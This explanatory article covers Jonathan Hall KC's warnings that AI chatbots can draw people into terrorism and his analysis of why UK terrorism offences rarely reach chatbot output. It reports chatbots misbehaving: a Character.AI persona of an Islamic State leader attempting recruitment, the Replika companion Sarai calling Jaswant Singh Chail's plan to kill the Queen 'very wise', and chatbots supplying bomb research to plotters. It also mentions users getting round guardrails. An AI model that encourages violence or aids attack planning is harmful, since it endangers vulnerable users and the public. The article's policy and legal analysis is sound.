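# Jonathan Hall KC on AI Chatbots, Radicalisation and Gaps in UK Terrorism Law

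## Who Jonathan Hall is and what he has said about chatbots

Jonathan Hall KC is a British barrister who, as the United Kingdom's Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation, warned for more than three years that talking to a chatbot could draw a person into terrorism. His central claim is that Parliament wrote the offences of encouraging terrorism and supporting terrorist groups with human speakers in mind, so when a chatbot produces the same words, there is often nobody a court could convict.

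The reviewer is a lawyer from outside government who examines how the terrorism laws work in practice and reports to Parliament every year. The reviewer has access to secret national security information and to the officials who handle it, according to the Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation's *Welcome to the Independent Reviewer’s website*. Hall kept a private practice as a barrister alongside the role, though the reviewing work increasingly displaced it. Hall (2026), in *The Terrorism Acts in 2024*, says he worked mainly from his barristers' chambers, had office space in the Home Office (the interior ministry) when he needed it, and has sat in on almost every meeting since 2019 of the group that advises on which organisations to ban.

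The reviewer's recommendations are not binding. The Home Secretary receives each annual report in draft, checks it for secrets and errors, lays it before Parliament and responds later. When Hall's 2026 report came out, the Home Office promised in a ministerial statement to consider his recommendations and to "respond formally in due course" (*Report of the Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation*, 2026). The reviewer's advice sometimes becomes law. The Home Office's *Reviewer of state threats and terrorism legislation appointed* (2026) credits Hall with helping to shape youth diversion orders, which aim to steer young people away from terrorism without a prosecution, and with prompting a new power against organisations that work for hostile states. Hall took office in May 2019 and left in November 2026. Rupert Jones, a former judge, succeeded him on 23 November.

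Hall also did an unusual amount of the job in public. He took calls on radio phone-ins and gave on-the-record interviews, reasoning that you do not understand something if you cannot explain it. Much of what he has said about AI is therefore in newspapers and speeches, where his claims are looser than in his official reports.

Generative AI is software that produces new text, images or sound in response to a user's request, and a chatbot built on it composes each reply afresh. Guardrails are restraints that developers build into such a system to stop it from, for instance, explaining how to make a bomb. Proscription is the government's power to ban a group that it believes is concerned in terrorism. Once a group is banned, inviting support for it is a crime.

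### The first warnings and the Character.AI experiment

In April 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT, Hall told the *Daily Mail* it was "entirely conceivable" that people would program chatbots to spread violent extremism or that chatbots would, "even worse, decide" to do so. He added that "AI-enabled attacks are probably round the corner", as Harrison Dupré reported in *New Fear*. Raffaello Pantucci, a counter-terrorism expert at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London think tank, told the same newspaper that a chatbot would suit a lone attacker who wanted understanding but was afraid to talk to other people. He also said it would be difficult to blame the company, which might not be able to control its own machine, according to RUSI's *AI chatbots could be 'easily be programmed' to groom young men* (2023). The debate has since centred on these two concerns, isolated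 users and the difficulty of assigning blame.

The National's *AI poses security threat, says UK counter terrorism advisor*, published on 5 June 2023, reports that Hall urged AI developers to drop their "tech utopian" mindset. He thought they focused on the benefits of AI and neglected to ask how a terrorist would use it. OODA Loop quotes him from the interview as saying that developers needed "some horrible little 15-year-old neo-Nazi in the room" with them and should hardwire their defences against whatever that teenager would try. He also said he was increasingly worried that chatbots would persuade vulnerable or neurodivergent people to launch attacks. His remedy at this stage was better engineering, but six months later he was asking for legislation.

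Hall described an experiment with chatbots in the *Daily Telegraph* on 1 January 2024. Posing as a member of the public, he had gone to Character.AI, a website where users design chatbots with a name and a personality for other users to talk to. He chatted with several that imitated militant and extremist groups. *Could Chatbots Seduce Us into Extremism?* (Allen, 2025) identifies one as "Abu Mohammad al-Adna", whose profile presented it as a senior leader of Islamic State, a proscribed organisation. Its replies expressed "total dedication and devotion" to the group and, by Hall's account, amounted to an attempt to recruit him, as the BBC reported in *Urgent need for terrorism AI laws, warns think tank*. Hall then made his own Osama bin Laden bot, which showed an "unbounded enthusiasm" for terrorism, and soon deleted it.

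Hall concluded that no crime had taken place because no human being had generated the messages. The Irish Examiner's *Terrorism legislation adviser says new laws are needed to combat AI chatbots* quotes him as writing, "Only human beings can commit terrorism offences." He found it hard to identify a person who could be legally responsible for what a chatbot generated. He thought the Online Safety Act 2023, the UK's new law on illegal and harmful online content, was laudable but "unsuited to sophisticated and generative AI". According to TechInformed's summary, this was because the Act did not account for chatbots that generate their own material instead of giving "pre-scripted responses" under human control. He wanted new laws that could apply to the people who train terrorist chatbots and, in the worst cases, the technology companies behind them.

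Character.AI replied that safety was a "top priority", that what Hall had found was unfortunate, and that its terms of service forbade hate speech and extremism. The company told the BBC that it trained its models to favour safe responses and acted promptly when users flagged a violation. Its appeal to the terms of service misses Hall's point. He had read them and objected that they prohibited only the submission of terrorist content by human users, not its generation by the bots. The company also has a principle that its products should never produce responses likely to harm users. This does cover the bots' output, but it is a statement of aims, and the al-Adna bot was evidence that the company had not met it.

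Hall's experiment is enough to prove that a popular site was hosting a bot that glorified a proscribed group, and the bin Laden bot showed how little skill it took to add another. But a few conversations of this kind offer almost no evidence of how many people come across such bots by themselves, and still less of whether one would influence a lonely teenager. Hall knew he was talking to a machine, he was testing it, and he was a very unlikely recruit.

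The test also does not show why people made the bots. Hall suspected "some shock value, experimentation, and possibly some satirical aspect" behind the ones he met. Allen, a researcher on far-right extremism, calls the exercise "crude but telling" and tried something similar on the same site in 2025. A bot modelled on the fascist philosopher Julius Evola recommended an Australian neo-Nazi network as a starting point. Another, whose username played on the name of the man who attacked two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, in 2019, answered that it was a thermal camera from the future and exploded into rainbow glitter. Extremist personas were therefore still easy to find nearly two years after Hall's article, but their names did not reliably indicate how they would respond.

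The experiment also does not prove the legal claim, because whether anyone committed an offence depends on what the statutes require of a speaker. It did illustrate the claim effectively. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a counter-extremism think tank, told the BBC that the government should "urgently consider" AI-specific legislation if companies could not show that they had invested enough in safety. The institute's monitoring had found that extremist groups were making "relatively limited" use of generative AI at the time.

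### Cars and the early internet

Hall returned to the subject in two speeches during 2024. The first, *CONTEST in 2024*, which he gave as reviewer that June, was mostly about the government's counter-terrorism strategy, CONTEST, but it helps explain why chatbots worried him. Police arrested three children for terrorism-related activity in 2002 and 40 in the year to March 2024. Hall thought that boys' use of the internet ("you might even say the internet's use of boys") was the most dynamic influence on terrorism and extremism in Great Britain, and he expected AI to strengthen it. The Online Safety Act had come too late for the jump in generative AI. He asked his audience to imagine a "godlike" chatbot of Anders Breivik, who murdered 77 people in Norway in 2011, or of Brenton Tarrant, the Christchurch attacker, dispensing wisdom in a virtual world. He said it made no sense to watch companies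 dash for growth and market share and think about a response only once the harms had spread.

That is an argument for acting before the evidence is in. In his second speech, *Generative AI, Drones, and Terrorism*, given in London on 22 October 2024, Hall acknowledged that he was relying on the "as yet unproven assumption" that terrorist words and images cause terrorist harm in the real world. He believed it, and pointed to the attacks that the Christchurch footage had explicitly inspired, but he noted that some people think this overstates the power of online content. He also said that AI might do some accidental good. If deepfakes (realistic fabricated images and video) became common enough, viewers might start to doubt genuine execution videos, like those that had helped attract people to Islamic State in Syria.

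Most of the October speech compares two older technologies, cars and the early internet. Terrorists use cars to kill people, as one did on Westminster Bridge in 2017, yet nobody proposes to ban cars or teaches schoolchildren to beware of them. Hall argues that this is because cars belong to a mature, regulated market. Manufacturers accept safety approvals because they want to sell cars, drivers need licences, and the authorities can link a vehicle to its owner. Counter-terrorism law plays very little part. Early internet companies, by contrast, grew as fast as they could, resisted the cost of moderation and identity checks, and ignored or played down the harm. This left the public with few effective rules and little effective choice, and the result, in Hall's phrase, was "moral panic".

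Hall argued that generative AI could follow either path, depending on the stage of its life cycle. At the top are the few companies that develop large language models, the systems underneath chatbots. These models are expensive to build, and their developers mostly accept that they need safety standards, as car makers do. Further down are small firms competing for market share, and at the bottom are billions of users. An app maker can modify the guardrails and a user can get round them. Hall's example was his own bin Laden bot, which had been "very easy" to make and which he suspected "no amount of upstream regulation" could have prevented.

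That example fits the scheme less neatly than Hall suggested. He may well have been right if "upstream" means the firms that train the underlying models. But the company running the site where he built the bot also chooses which characters to host. Allen reports that Character.AI removed chatbots based on Disney characters when the Walt Disney Company demanded it, while many personas of real extremists stayed up. It could presumably remove a bin Laden chatbot too. The car model may therefore apply further down the life cycle than Hall allowed, at least where a business with something to lose stands between the AI model and the user. It does not work when people run modified models on their own machines, and his call for new laws against "harmful precursor behaviour", meaning conduct that comes before any attack, is more persuasive in those cases.

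### The 2025 annex and the report still to come

Hall's fullest treatment of the subject is an annex entitled "Generative AI" in his annual report *The Terrorism Acts in 2023*, which reached Parliament on 15 July 2025. In it he sorts the possible terrorist harms into seven categories, the same ones that he had sketched in the October speech:

- Propaganda productivity: quicker and cheaper translation and artwork for the kind of material terrorists already put out.
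- Propaganda innovation: new forms of propaganda, such as deepfakes of dead leaders who talk to the viewer.
- Chatbot radicalisation: conversation with a chatbot that draws a person towards terrorism.
- Attack facilitation: practical help with scouting a target, avoiding surveillance or using a weapon.
- Attack innovation: new methods of attack, from toxins to malicious code.
- Moderation evasion: altering or mass-producing content so that platforms' automatic filters miss it.
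- Social degradation: disinformation that leaves society angrier and more divided, and terrorism likelier to take root.

Several of these are old crimes done faster, and Hall thinks existing law copes with most of them. He had said in October that chatbot radicalisation was the category that concerned him most, because "laws against terrorist speech are designed with human speakers in mind". The annex adds the idea of a closed loop, a private conversation between one person and a chatbot. It is also more cautious than his newspaper interviews. In it, Hall stresses that he knew of only one case anywhere in which a chatbot appeared to have discussed planning an attack, that of the Windsor Castle intruder Jaswant Singh Chail. He left AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, outside the scope of the annex.

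The government took until 11 December 2025 to publish its response to the report. The Home Secretary, Shabana Mahmood, announced the response in a written statement (Mahmood (2025), in *Terrorism Legislation*). Hall returned to the annex in March 2026 in *Round 2*, his note as reviewer on future online safety regulation. Ministers were then seeking wide powers to place duties on AI services, and he pointed out that those powers would not in themselves make it illegal to possess or pass on an AI tool designed to create illegal content.

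His next annual report came out on 29 April 2026. Hall described it as his "seventh and penultimate" and promised that the last would focus on the digital dimensions of terrorism and counter-terrorism, because "slow law lags behind fast tech". His Manchester speech that July, *Online Content or Online Emotion* (2026), may give some idea of his direction. He argued that policy should target emotional manipulation and abandon disinformation as a category. A chatbot that poses as a devoted friend seems an obvious example of such manipulation, but Hall mentioned chatbots only once, in passing. His concrete proposal was to remove anonymity from large accounts that spread rage on social media, which would not address a closed loop between a user and a chatbot.

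The promised report had not appeared by the end of November 2026. The newest annual report on the reviewer's website was still the one from April, and *Speeches and articles* listed the Manchester address as Hall's latest speech. The delay is not unusual, since Hall usually submitted his draft in November and his previous two reports were published the following July and April. On the same timetable, his final report would come out in 2027, after his departure. Until then, the annex of July 2025 remains the most complete version of his argument.

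## Why terrorism law mostly misses what a chatbot says

In the annex, Hall compares generative AI to a "wicked child" because it can do harm but the criminal law cannot hold it responsible. Prosecutors therefore have to find a person to blame. Just as they would look into the upbringing, schooling and company of a child too young to prosecute, they would ask who trained the chatbot and on what material, who weakened its guardrails, who put it online and who typed the prompt. Each of those people contributed to what the chatbot said, but none of them could have predicted its exact words.

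Hall considers most of these people too remote from any attack for terrorism law to cover. He rules out liability for firms that supply computing power and for makers of general-purpose models with poor guardrails, whom he likens to knife manufacturers. He would also normally exclude a crowd of users like the one that taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay to produce racist abuse in 2016, because the blame is divided among too many people. He thinks Parliament might reasonably punish those who set out to produce terrorist content, for instance by assembling a special dataset for a terrorist model or by building a chatbot for the purpose. He argues that the existing offences would usually not cover even them.

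### Five offences and two suspects

Hall's "documentary offences" are five crimes that people commit with words or images. Two are in the Terrorism Act 2006 and three in the Terrorism Act 2000:

- Section 1 of the 2006 Act: publishing a statement that a reasonable person would probably understand as encouraging the public to commit terrorism, while intending that effect or being reckless about it.
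- Section 2 of the 2006 Act: passing on a publication that encourages terrorism or helps people to commit it, or providing a service through which others can get one, again with intent or recklessness.
- Section 12(1) of the 2000 Act: inviting support for a proscribed organisation.
- Section 12(1A) of the 2000 Act: expressing an opinion that supports a proscribed organisation, while reckless about whether the people addressed will be encouraged to support it.
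- Section 13 of the 2000 Act: displaying an article in public, or publishing an image of one, in a way that arouses reasonable suspicion that the person belongs to or supports a proscribed organisation.

A reckless person knows of a risk and unreasonably takes it. The maximum sentence is 15 years for sections 1 and 2, 14 years for both section 12 offences and six months for section 13.

Suppose that A builds a chatbot to praise a banned group and to tell people why the group deserves their backing. B finds the bot and talks to it, alone, every night for a month. If a human being were speaking, section 12 would fit best. Section 1 would apply only if the praise went further and encouraged people to commit terrorism, for example by glorifying past attacks as something to copy. On Hall's analysis, the possible charges fail for these reasons:

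| Offence | Person | Why a prosecution fails |
|---|---|---|
| All five documentary offences | B, in a private chat | No other human being receives the words |
| Sections 1, 2, 12(1) and 12(1A) | B, when the bot posts in public | Prosecutors cannot prove that B knew what the bot would say |
| Sections 1 and 13 | A | A did not publish the words |
| Section 2 | A | The bot writes new material; it does not give access to an existing publication |
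| Sections 12(1) and 12(1A) | A | Supplying a bot is different from inviting support or voicing an opinion |
| Section 5, Terrorism Act 2006 (preparing terrorism) | A | Encouragement is not itself an act of terrorism |
| Sections 44 and 45, Serious Crime Act 2007 (assisting crime) | A | In private, B commits no crime for A to assist; in public, A's intentions and link to B are hard to prove |

Some of these reasons are much stronger than others.

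### B alone with the bot

The private chat is Hall's closed loop, and his reasoning about it is almost impossible to rebut. B can type that the group's fighters are heroes and should kill again, however inflammatory the prompts become, without committing an offence under section 1. That section requires a statement published to members of the public, and no other person sees B's words. Section 12(1A) requires "a person to whom the expression is directed", and the bot is not a person. B cannot conspire with it either. The whole conversation therefore falls outside terrorism law unless B starts preparing an attack or collects instructions for one.

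B's position changes as soon as B shares the material. If B posts a paragraph from the bot under B's own name, B has adopted and published the words, and the documentary offences apply in the usual way.

If a human recruiter sent B the same messages, B would still commit no documentary offence just by reading them, but the recruiter could be charged with inviting support under section 12(1), which does not require publication. B's freedom to read praise of a banned group is therefore not new. The closed loop differs because it has no human speaker to charge, and whether this matters depends on whether A can be prosecuted instead.

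Section 1 probably wouldn't apply even to the human recruiter, because it covers only statements to the public. Hall opposes extending it to private communications, which he says would have "far-reaching and not necessarily desirable consequences". The government has since commissioned a separate review of the offence, according to the Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation's *Independent Review of Section 1 Terrorism Act 2006*. The review's *Terms of Reference* (2026) include how section 1 "can and should operate in the online environment", but do not mention AI.

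### The same bot in public

Now suppose A's bot joins an open Telegram channel, where thousands of people can read its answers. B asks it about the banned group, and it posts a eulogy. There is an audience this time, but B's state of mind is an obstacle to prosecution. Hall argues that B cannot be guilty under section 1 or 2 unless prosecutors prove that B could predict the output. For section 12, they would have to show that B was inviting support, or voicing an opinion, through a machine whose exact words B did not know.

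A later UK Supreme Court judgment, *R v ABJ; R v BDN* (2026), supports him on the need for knowledge. Two people had been charged under section 12(1A) over what they said about the conflict between Israel and Hamas in October 2023, one in a speech in Brighton and the other with a placard and a loudhailer outside Downing Street. The court held that a defendant must know that the opinion supports the organisation and that it risks encouraging the people addressed to do the same. The defendant must also have meant those people to hear or read it. The Brighton speaker had therefore not "directed" her words to people who watched a clip that the *Daily Mail* later put online.

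The judgment does not discuss AI, and it does not go far enough to support Hall's argument. A person can know that an opinion supports a banned group without knowing exactly how a machine will phrase it. If B has watched the bot praise the group fifty times and then asks it to tell the channel why the group is right, B has a very good idea of what it will say. Hall himself says that a chatbot's output "overwhelmingly depends" on what people ask it, and that even a bin Laden bot will supply a recipe for lemon sponge on request. This is hard to reconcile with treating the output as unpredictable when a prosecutor needs to prove what B knew.

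His argument is much stronger for an ordinary chatbot that produces something vile in response to a vague question. With A's purpose-built bot, prosecuting B looks difficult but possible. B could argue that the opinion was the bot's, and section 1 provides a defence for someone who was only reckless and can show that the statement clearly did not reflect their views.

Section 13 may be the easiest charge to bring, because it depends on how B's conduct looks to others. Hall's example is a user who types "I love Hamas, show me the flag of Hamas" and adds that the image is for online friends. The charge would still require a court to treat B as the person who published the image.

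### Why A usually escapes as well

A is the more obvious person to blame, but the documentary offences apply to people who speak, publish or distribute, and A has only built the bot. Hall thinks A "would not appear to be" the publisher of the bot's words. He cites a 2009 libel case in which the High Court held that Google had not published the text snippets its search engine generated automatically.

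This is one of the weaker steps in Hall's argument. Libel law has its own idea of a publisher, but section 20 of the 2006 Act defines publishing for section 1, and its definition includes providing an electronic service that gives the public access to a statement. If A only wrote the software and handed it over, Hall is probably right. If A keeps the bot running on the open channel, A looks much more like a publisher, and the question would then be what A intended. The definition doesn't help with the closed loop, because the public has no access to B's private chat.

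Section 2 raises a similar problem. It applies to anyone who provides a service that enables others to "obtain, read, listen to or look at" a terrorist publication. Hall reads this as meaning publications that already exist. The section's wording gives him some support, because a court must judge whether something is a terrorist publication as at the time of the defendant's conduct, and when A releases the bot, no publication exists yet. But if A runs the service for months, A's conduct continues as the bot produces replies, and a stored reply could count as a "record" containing "matter to be read". Hall relies on the section's context, and a court could disagree with him.

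Prosecutors might turn next to section 5 of the 2006 Act, which punishes any conduct in preparation for terrorism and carries a life sentence. It requires an intention to commit acts of terrorism or to help someone else commit them. Praising a banned group is a crime, but it is not an act of terrorism, so preparing a machine to do it falls outside the section. Hall advises against widening section 5 to fill the gap. It covers any conduct at all, so a person could become a terrorist by sharpening a pencil with the intention of writing an encouraging placard. (The annex dates section 5 to the 2000 Act at this point, and makes the same slip with sections 1 and 2 elsewhere. All three are in the 2006 Act.)

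### The Serious Crime Act 2007

That leaves inchoate liability, which covers the early stages of a crime. A and B could be guilty of conspiracy if they had planned the propaganda together, but in the example they have never met. The Serious Crime Act 2007 looks more promising because it punishes acts "capable of encouraging or assisting" an offence even if nobody commits it. Section 44 applies if A intends to encourage or assist the offence, and section 45 applies if A believes that someone will commit it and that A's act will help.

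In the closed loop, neither section applies because B's conversation is not a crime, so A has not assisted one. That would be true even if A had designed the bot specifically to radicalise lonely people and had written as much in a diary. This is the strongest part of Hall's case and most deserves attention, because it does not depend on anything being hard to prove.

When the bot posts in public, the obstacles are more practical. Hall accepts that section 44 could apply to someone who, with the necessary intent, gives a propaganda tool directly to a user. A person further back in the chain is liable only if he or she "arranges for" someone else to assist, and Hall thinks that training a model which a third party later hosts would not qualify. Prosecutors would also have to prove that the defendant intended to assist one of the narrow documentary offences, rather than extremist propaganda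 in general. It is not enough that the offence was foreseeable.

Hall calls this difficulty insuperable, but that seems too strong in A's case. Most extremist propaganda is lawful under the terrorism statutes, but a bot with written instructions to win support for a named banned group is designed to do what section 12 prohibits. Section 44 does not expressly require A to deal with B in person, so uploading the bot for anyone to use might itself be an act capable of assisting. Under section 47 of the same Act, prosecutors can rely on A's state of mind in place of B's if A would have been guilty had A done the same thing, so A could still be convicted even if B did not know what the bot would post.

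Section 45 of the Serious Crime Act covers some terrorism offences but not others. Parliament worried about convicting people who merely believe they are assisting a crime that is itself several steps away from violence, so Schedule 3 excludes sections 1, 2 and 5 of the Terrorism Act 2006, and most of section 6 on terrorist training, from section 45. It does not exclude sections 12 and 13 of the Terrorism Act 2000. Section 45 is therefore available in principle against someone who expects a chatbot's users to invite support for a banned group with it, but not against someone who expects them to urge the public to plant bombs. Hall calls the inconsistency arguably anomalous, and it is difficult to think of a good reason for it.

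Prosecutors rarely use these provisions, and Hall believes the drafting may be why. The House of Commons Justice Committee (2013), echoing the Court of Appeal, called them "tortuous". The Act also provides a defence of acting reasonably, but Hall finds it hard to predict how a court would apply it to the developer of a general-purpose model with many good uses and some terrible ones.

A developer who builds a chatbot innocently, learns that people are misusing it and does nothing might also be liable under the Serious Crime Act, because failing to take reasonable steps to discharge a duty can count as assisting a crime. But the developer must first have a duty to act. In *R v Miller*, a 1982 arson case about a man who did nothing about a fire that his own cigarette had started, English judges recognised that a person who creates a danger must try to counteract it. Hall thinks it "highly doubtful"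 that a court would treat an unsafe chatbot as the same kind of danger. He knows of no precedent for such a duty where the danger comes from helping other people to produce speech, and the maker of a word processor has never had to stop customers from typing terrorist leaflets. He also doubts that it is fair to call someone a terrorist for an omission.

### If the bot helps to plan an attack

Most of the legal difficulty disappears if A instead builds the bot to help people carry out attacks, and B asks it how to drive a van into a crowd on a bridge. The conversation is just as private, but the offences that cover attack planning do not require an audience.

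If B intends to carry out the attack, asking the question is preparation under section 5, and possessing the computer for that purpose is an offence under section 57 of the Terrorism Act 2000. Even without proof of a plan, section 58 of the same Act makes it a crime to collect or possess information likely to be useful to a terrorist, though a defence of reasonable excuse covers journalists and academic researchers. The information must be of practical use. In *R v K* (2008, reported in the New Law Journal), the Court of Appeal held that a document that simply encourages terrorism falls outside section 58, so the section can cover the van instructions but not the eulogy.

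A faces even greater criminal liability. Building the bot with intent to help someone commit terrorism is itself preparation under section 5. Section 57 covers the device that holds the model, and the offences of providing weapons or terrorist training may also apply. If A has specially adapted the model to supply attack instructions, Hall argues that the model itself is useful information under section 58, even though it produces a manual only when a user asks. The House of Lords had already accepted that an electronic key to useful information could count.

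Hall concludes that the law is adequate wherever someone intends to use AI for an attack, and he is surely right about the serious cases. There are some gaps where intent is missing. A user who accesses a model online does not obviously possess it. Section 58 covers viewing "a document or record" over the internet, but Hall says this would not include every exchange with a chatbot. He expects fewer prosecutions under section 58 if people stop keeping bomb manuals and ask a chatbot when they need information. He also does not think that a person who teaches himself terrorist methods with a general chatbot has received "training", because no other person has provided it.

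The law also covers ordinary propaganda well. Someone who uses AI to translate an al-Qaeda magazine for circulation, or to make a deepfake of the Christchurch attacker calling for more murders, sees the result before publishing it. The software is then like any other editing tool, and the user is liable for the documentary offences. Much terrorist material, including many atrocity pictures, falls outside those offences, whether or not AI is used to make it.

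The gap is therefore narrower than Hall's line that "only human beings can commit terrorism offences" suggests. It covers words that a chatbot composes itself, that encourage or praise terrorism without giving practical help, and that no person knowingly adopts. It is widest in private conversation, where Hall most fears that a lonely person might come under a chatbot's influence.

### The limits of the Online Safety Act

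The Online Safety Act 2023 imposes duties on companies without requiring anyone to convict a user, but it defines "terrorism content" by reference to the terrorism offences. Hall calls this definition "parasitic" on terrorism legislation. If a chatbot's words are not part of an offence, they are not terrorism content, and a platform has no duty to remove them on that ground.

To treat content as illegal under section 192 of the Online Safety Act, a platform must also have reasonable grounds to infer every element of the offence, including the state of mind, and no reasonable grounds to infer that a defence might succeed. Hall raised this difficulty in a note on the bill, pointing out that words do not normally amount to a terrorist offence without a mental element or the absence of a defence (Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation, 2022).

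For bots, section 192 requires the platform to consider the state of mind of a person "who may be assumed to control the bot". Hall objects that the Act does not explain what control means. Ofcom, the regulator, treated bots in its draft guidance as simple tools for posting pre-programmed messages. That describes a spam account well enough, but a chatbot writes its own replies, and A, B and the company hosting it could each claim that someone else controlled it.

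The rule may still be more useful than this criticism implies. Hall concedes that bot-generated posts could count as terrorism content "with the right assumptions". If A's bot keeps praising a banned group on an open channel, a platform could sensibly assume that whoever set it up wanted this. The platform needs only reasonable grounds to infer that, whereas a jury would have to be sure. It might therefore have to remove the bot's posts even if a jury could never convict A. The assumption is much harder to make about a general chatbot whose developer tried to prevent such answers.

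The rule also has little effect on B's private chats. As enacted, before ministers sought wider powers over AI services, the Online Safety Act defined a "user-to-user service" as one where users may encounter what other users generate, upload or share. A site where people publish chatbots for each other could meet that test, but a bot that answers only B, in chats nobody else can see, probably would not.

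Hall thinks human and automated moderators are very unlikely to apply terrorism law accurately. He expects platforms to take down most terrorist material for more mundane reasons, such as a breach of their own rules on violence.

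## Whether chatbots radicalise people: the evidence

The gap in the law matters only if a private conversation with a chatbot can move someone towards violence. Hall thinks it can, mostly because of how chatbots behave. In the annex he calls them patient, always available, persuasive and friendly. They follow a conversation from one message to the next, so they can feel like a friend or a mentor. Unlike a noisy extremist forum, a chatbot responds to one person and tends to tell them what they want to hear. Hall thinks the risk is greatest for lonely, unhappy people who are already drawn to nihilism or extreme answers and have nobody to contradict them.

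All of this can happen even if no terrorist built the chatbot. Hall believes that many of the children who fell into extremism over the previous five years had sought it out because they wanted meaning and fulfilment.

Sceptics also point out that users have to seek out the material. Gareth Mott, a researcher at RUSI, argued in The Naked Scientists' *AI chatbots found to endorse terrorism* (2024) that a determined person could probably get radicalising material out of any chatbot. He thought the result would be better evidence about that person than about the software. Without a chatbot, the same person might turn to pamphlets or like-minded friends, as people did before social networks. He doubted that radicalisation by chatbot would become common.

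Hall concedes that a chatbot's output depends mostly on what the user asks, and that little terrorism results from the great deal of harmful material people produce online. He gives the example of Darren Osborne, who murdered a worshipper near Finsbury Park Mosque in 2017 after becoming obsessed with a BBC programme about grooming gangs, which nobody would call terrorist propaganda. As Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation, Hall had already called the link from content to harm unproven.

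Researchers were debating the internet's role in radicalisation long before ChatGPT. ICSR's *Research Perspectives on Online Radicalisation* (2017), a literature review from a research centre at King's College London, reported a consensus that the internet alone does not cause radicalisation but can speed up a person's move towards violence. It also found little empirical evidence for most of the field's conclusions. CREST's *Online Radicalisation*, a later review, still found only limited research on whether extremist content affects violent behaviour. People who radicalised entirely online tended to show the least intent and capability, while those who mixed online and offline contact showed the most intent. This gives some reason to doubt that a closed loop between a user and a chatbot would produce many attackers, although the finding is based on videos and social networks rather than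 chatbots. The terrorism researchers Broekaert and Clarke warn against assuming that each new technology brings mass radicalisation.

Mott's point about substitution is persuasive when applied to someone who has already decided what to believe. It is weaker for a lonely teenager with no like-minded friends, because a chatbot can answer his doubts and tell him at any hour that he is right, which a pamphlet cannot do. Hall had only one actual case from which to judge whether this difference has ever turned anyone violent.

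### Jaswant Singh Chail and Sarai

Shortly after eight on Christmas morning in 2021, a police officer found Jaswant Singh Chail, aged 19, walking through the private grounds of Windsor Castle in a metal mask. He was holding a loaded crossbow with the safety catch off and said he was there to kill the Queen. When the officer drew a taser and shouted at him to drop the weapon, he did. *Sentencing Remarks of Mr Justice Hilliard* (2023), which followed six days of psychiatric evidence, sets out the events that led up to this.

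Chail had joined Replika, an app for creating artificial companions, on 2 December and created one called Sarai. *How a chatbot encouraged a man who wanted to kill the Queen* (BBC, 2023) reports that the two exchanged more than 5,000 messages, which works out at over 200 a day. On 5 December he told Sarai he was an assassin and asked whether it still loved him. When he wrote on the 17th that his purpose was to assassinate the Queen, it replied that this was "very wise" and that it knew he was well trained. Five days later he asked whether he could go after his target sooner than planned, and it reassured him that he could.

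However, when Chail wrote that he would probably die, Sarai answered that his purpose was to live. On Christmas Eve it told him it would never let him die, but it also agreed that they would be united in death.

Chail was already planning to kill the Queen when he started using the chatbot. He told a psychiatrist that a family visit to Amritsar in 2018 had left him angry about the 1919 massacre there, and that he had come up with the plan in early 2021. That spring he applied for military and police jobs, partly to get close to the royal family. He was researching the Queen's Christmas movements by September and bought the crossbow on 9 November, more than three weeks before he opened the app.

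Hilliard found that Chail had lost touch with reality by Christmas Day, and thought that his psychosis could have begun in September at the earliest. Chail identified with a villain from *Star Wars* and believed he was communicating with an angel through the chatbot. He had heard a woman's voice since childhood, when he was sexually abused, and he told hospital staff that the voice and the app were the same person. Replika therefore seems to have given him a new way to get replies from a figure he already knew. The judge also accepted that Chail was autistic and had mild to moderate depression. But he held that the idea of killing the Queen was not a product of mental illness, because Chail had formed it before he became psychotic.

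The judge made no finding that the chatbot, Sarai, caused the crime, but two of the psychiatrists thought it had encouraged Chail. Dr Brown, who treated him at Broadmoor, a high-security hospital, said that a lonely, depressed and suicidal man would have been particularly vulnerable to the encouragement Sarai appeared to give. Professor Blackwood, instructed by the prosecution, did not believe that Chail was psychotic or autistic, but also thought the supportive replies might have reinforced Chail's intentions. Chail told Dr Brown that joining Sarai after death had been quite a big motive.

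Chail told the police that, while hiding in what he thought was the perfect position, he remembered Sarai telling him that his purpose was to live, and so he gave himself up. Hilliard accepted this explanation. The same three weeks of conversation with the chatbot may therefore have strengthened Chail's resolve and then helped to end the attack.

Chail pleaded guilty to attempting to injure or alarm the Sovereign under the Treason Act 1842, having an offensive weapon and making threats to kill. None of the charges was a terrorism offence. Hilliard sentenced him to nine years in custody with a further five on licence, and ordered him to stay at Broadmoor until he was well enough for prison. Chail's case is good evidence that a chatbot can reinforce a very ill person's plan, but poor evidence that it can supply one.

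### The cases since

Hall's statement that he knew of no other case of a chatbot discussing attack-planning probably dates from late 2024, since the annex cites his October 2024 speech. The statement was out of date before Parliament received the report in July 2025.

Allen lists five cases from 2025 in which extremists consulted generative AI while planning violence: the New Year's Day Cybertruck explosion in Las Vegas, the bombing of a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, a mass stabbing at a school in Finland, an attempted knife attack on Israeli police officers and a foiled plot in Singapore. *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks* (McElroy, 2026) reports on another case, the deadly explosion at the Red Fort in New Delhi in November 2025. The non-profit Tech Against Terrorism found that the al-Qaeda-aligned group behind it had used ChatGPT to research bomb-making.

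None of these attacks was in the UK. In all of them, the known use of AI was to get practical information, and nothing in these accounts suggests that a chatbot persuaded the attackers to want an attack. The most organised use so far doesn't suggest this kind of persuasion either, because the users had already joined jihadist groups. ADF Magazine reported that Antonia Juelich, a Cambridge researcher, interviewed former members of Boko Haram and found that the group and its rival, Islamic State West Africa Province, had specialised units and internal training for using chatbots.

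The largest collection of Western cases is *“Tell me how to make a bomb”*, published on 28 October 2026 by the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT), a research institute in The Hague. The paper identifies at least eleven terrorist and extremist plots in Europe and North America since the start of 2025 that involved generative AI, and analyses twelve violent plots in which chatbots played a part. It opens with a teenager whom police arrested in Montreal in late August on suspicion of planning a school attack, allegedly with some help from AI.

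Eleven plots in under two years is far more than Hall's one. But ICCT chose its cases because they involved AI, and concentrated on operational use, so the review cannot show whether chatbots made any of the plots more likely. Chatbots are now an ordinary way to look things up, so as more people use them, more plotters will too, even if no chatbot persuades anyone.

Cases of persuasion are much rarer. In December 2025, Allen still considered Chail's the only confirmed case of a chatbot helping to radicalise someone towards political violence. The closest other case in Allen's *You Talkin’ to Me?* (2025) is that of a 17-year-old in France who allegedly used ChatGPT to prepare a jihadist attack and claims that it partly radicalised him. A defendant has an obvious reason to blame the software, and the case was still before the courts when Allen wrote.

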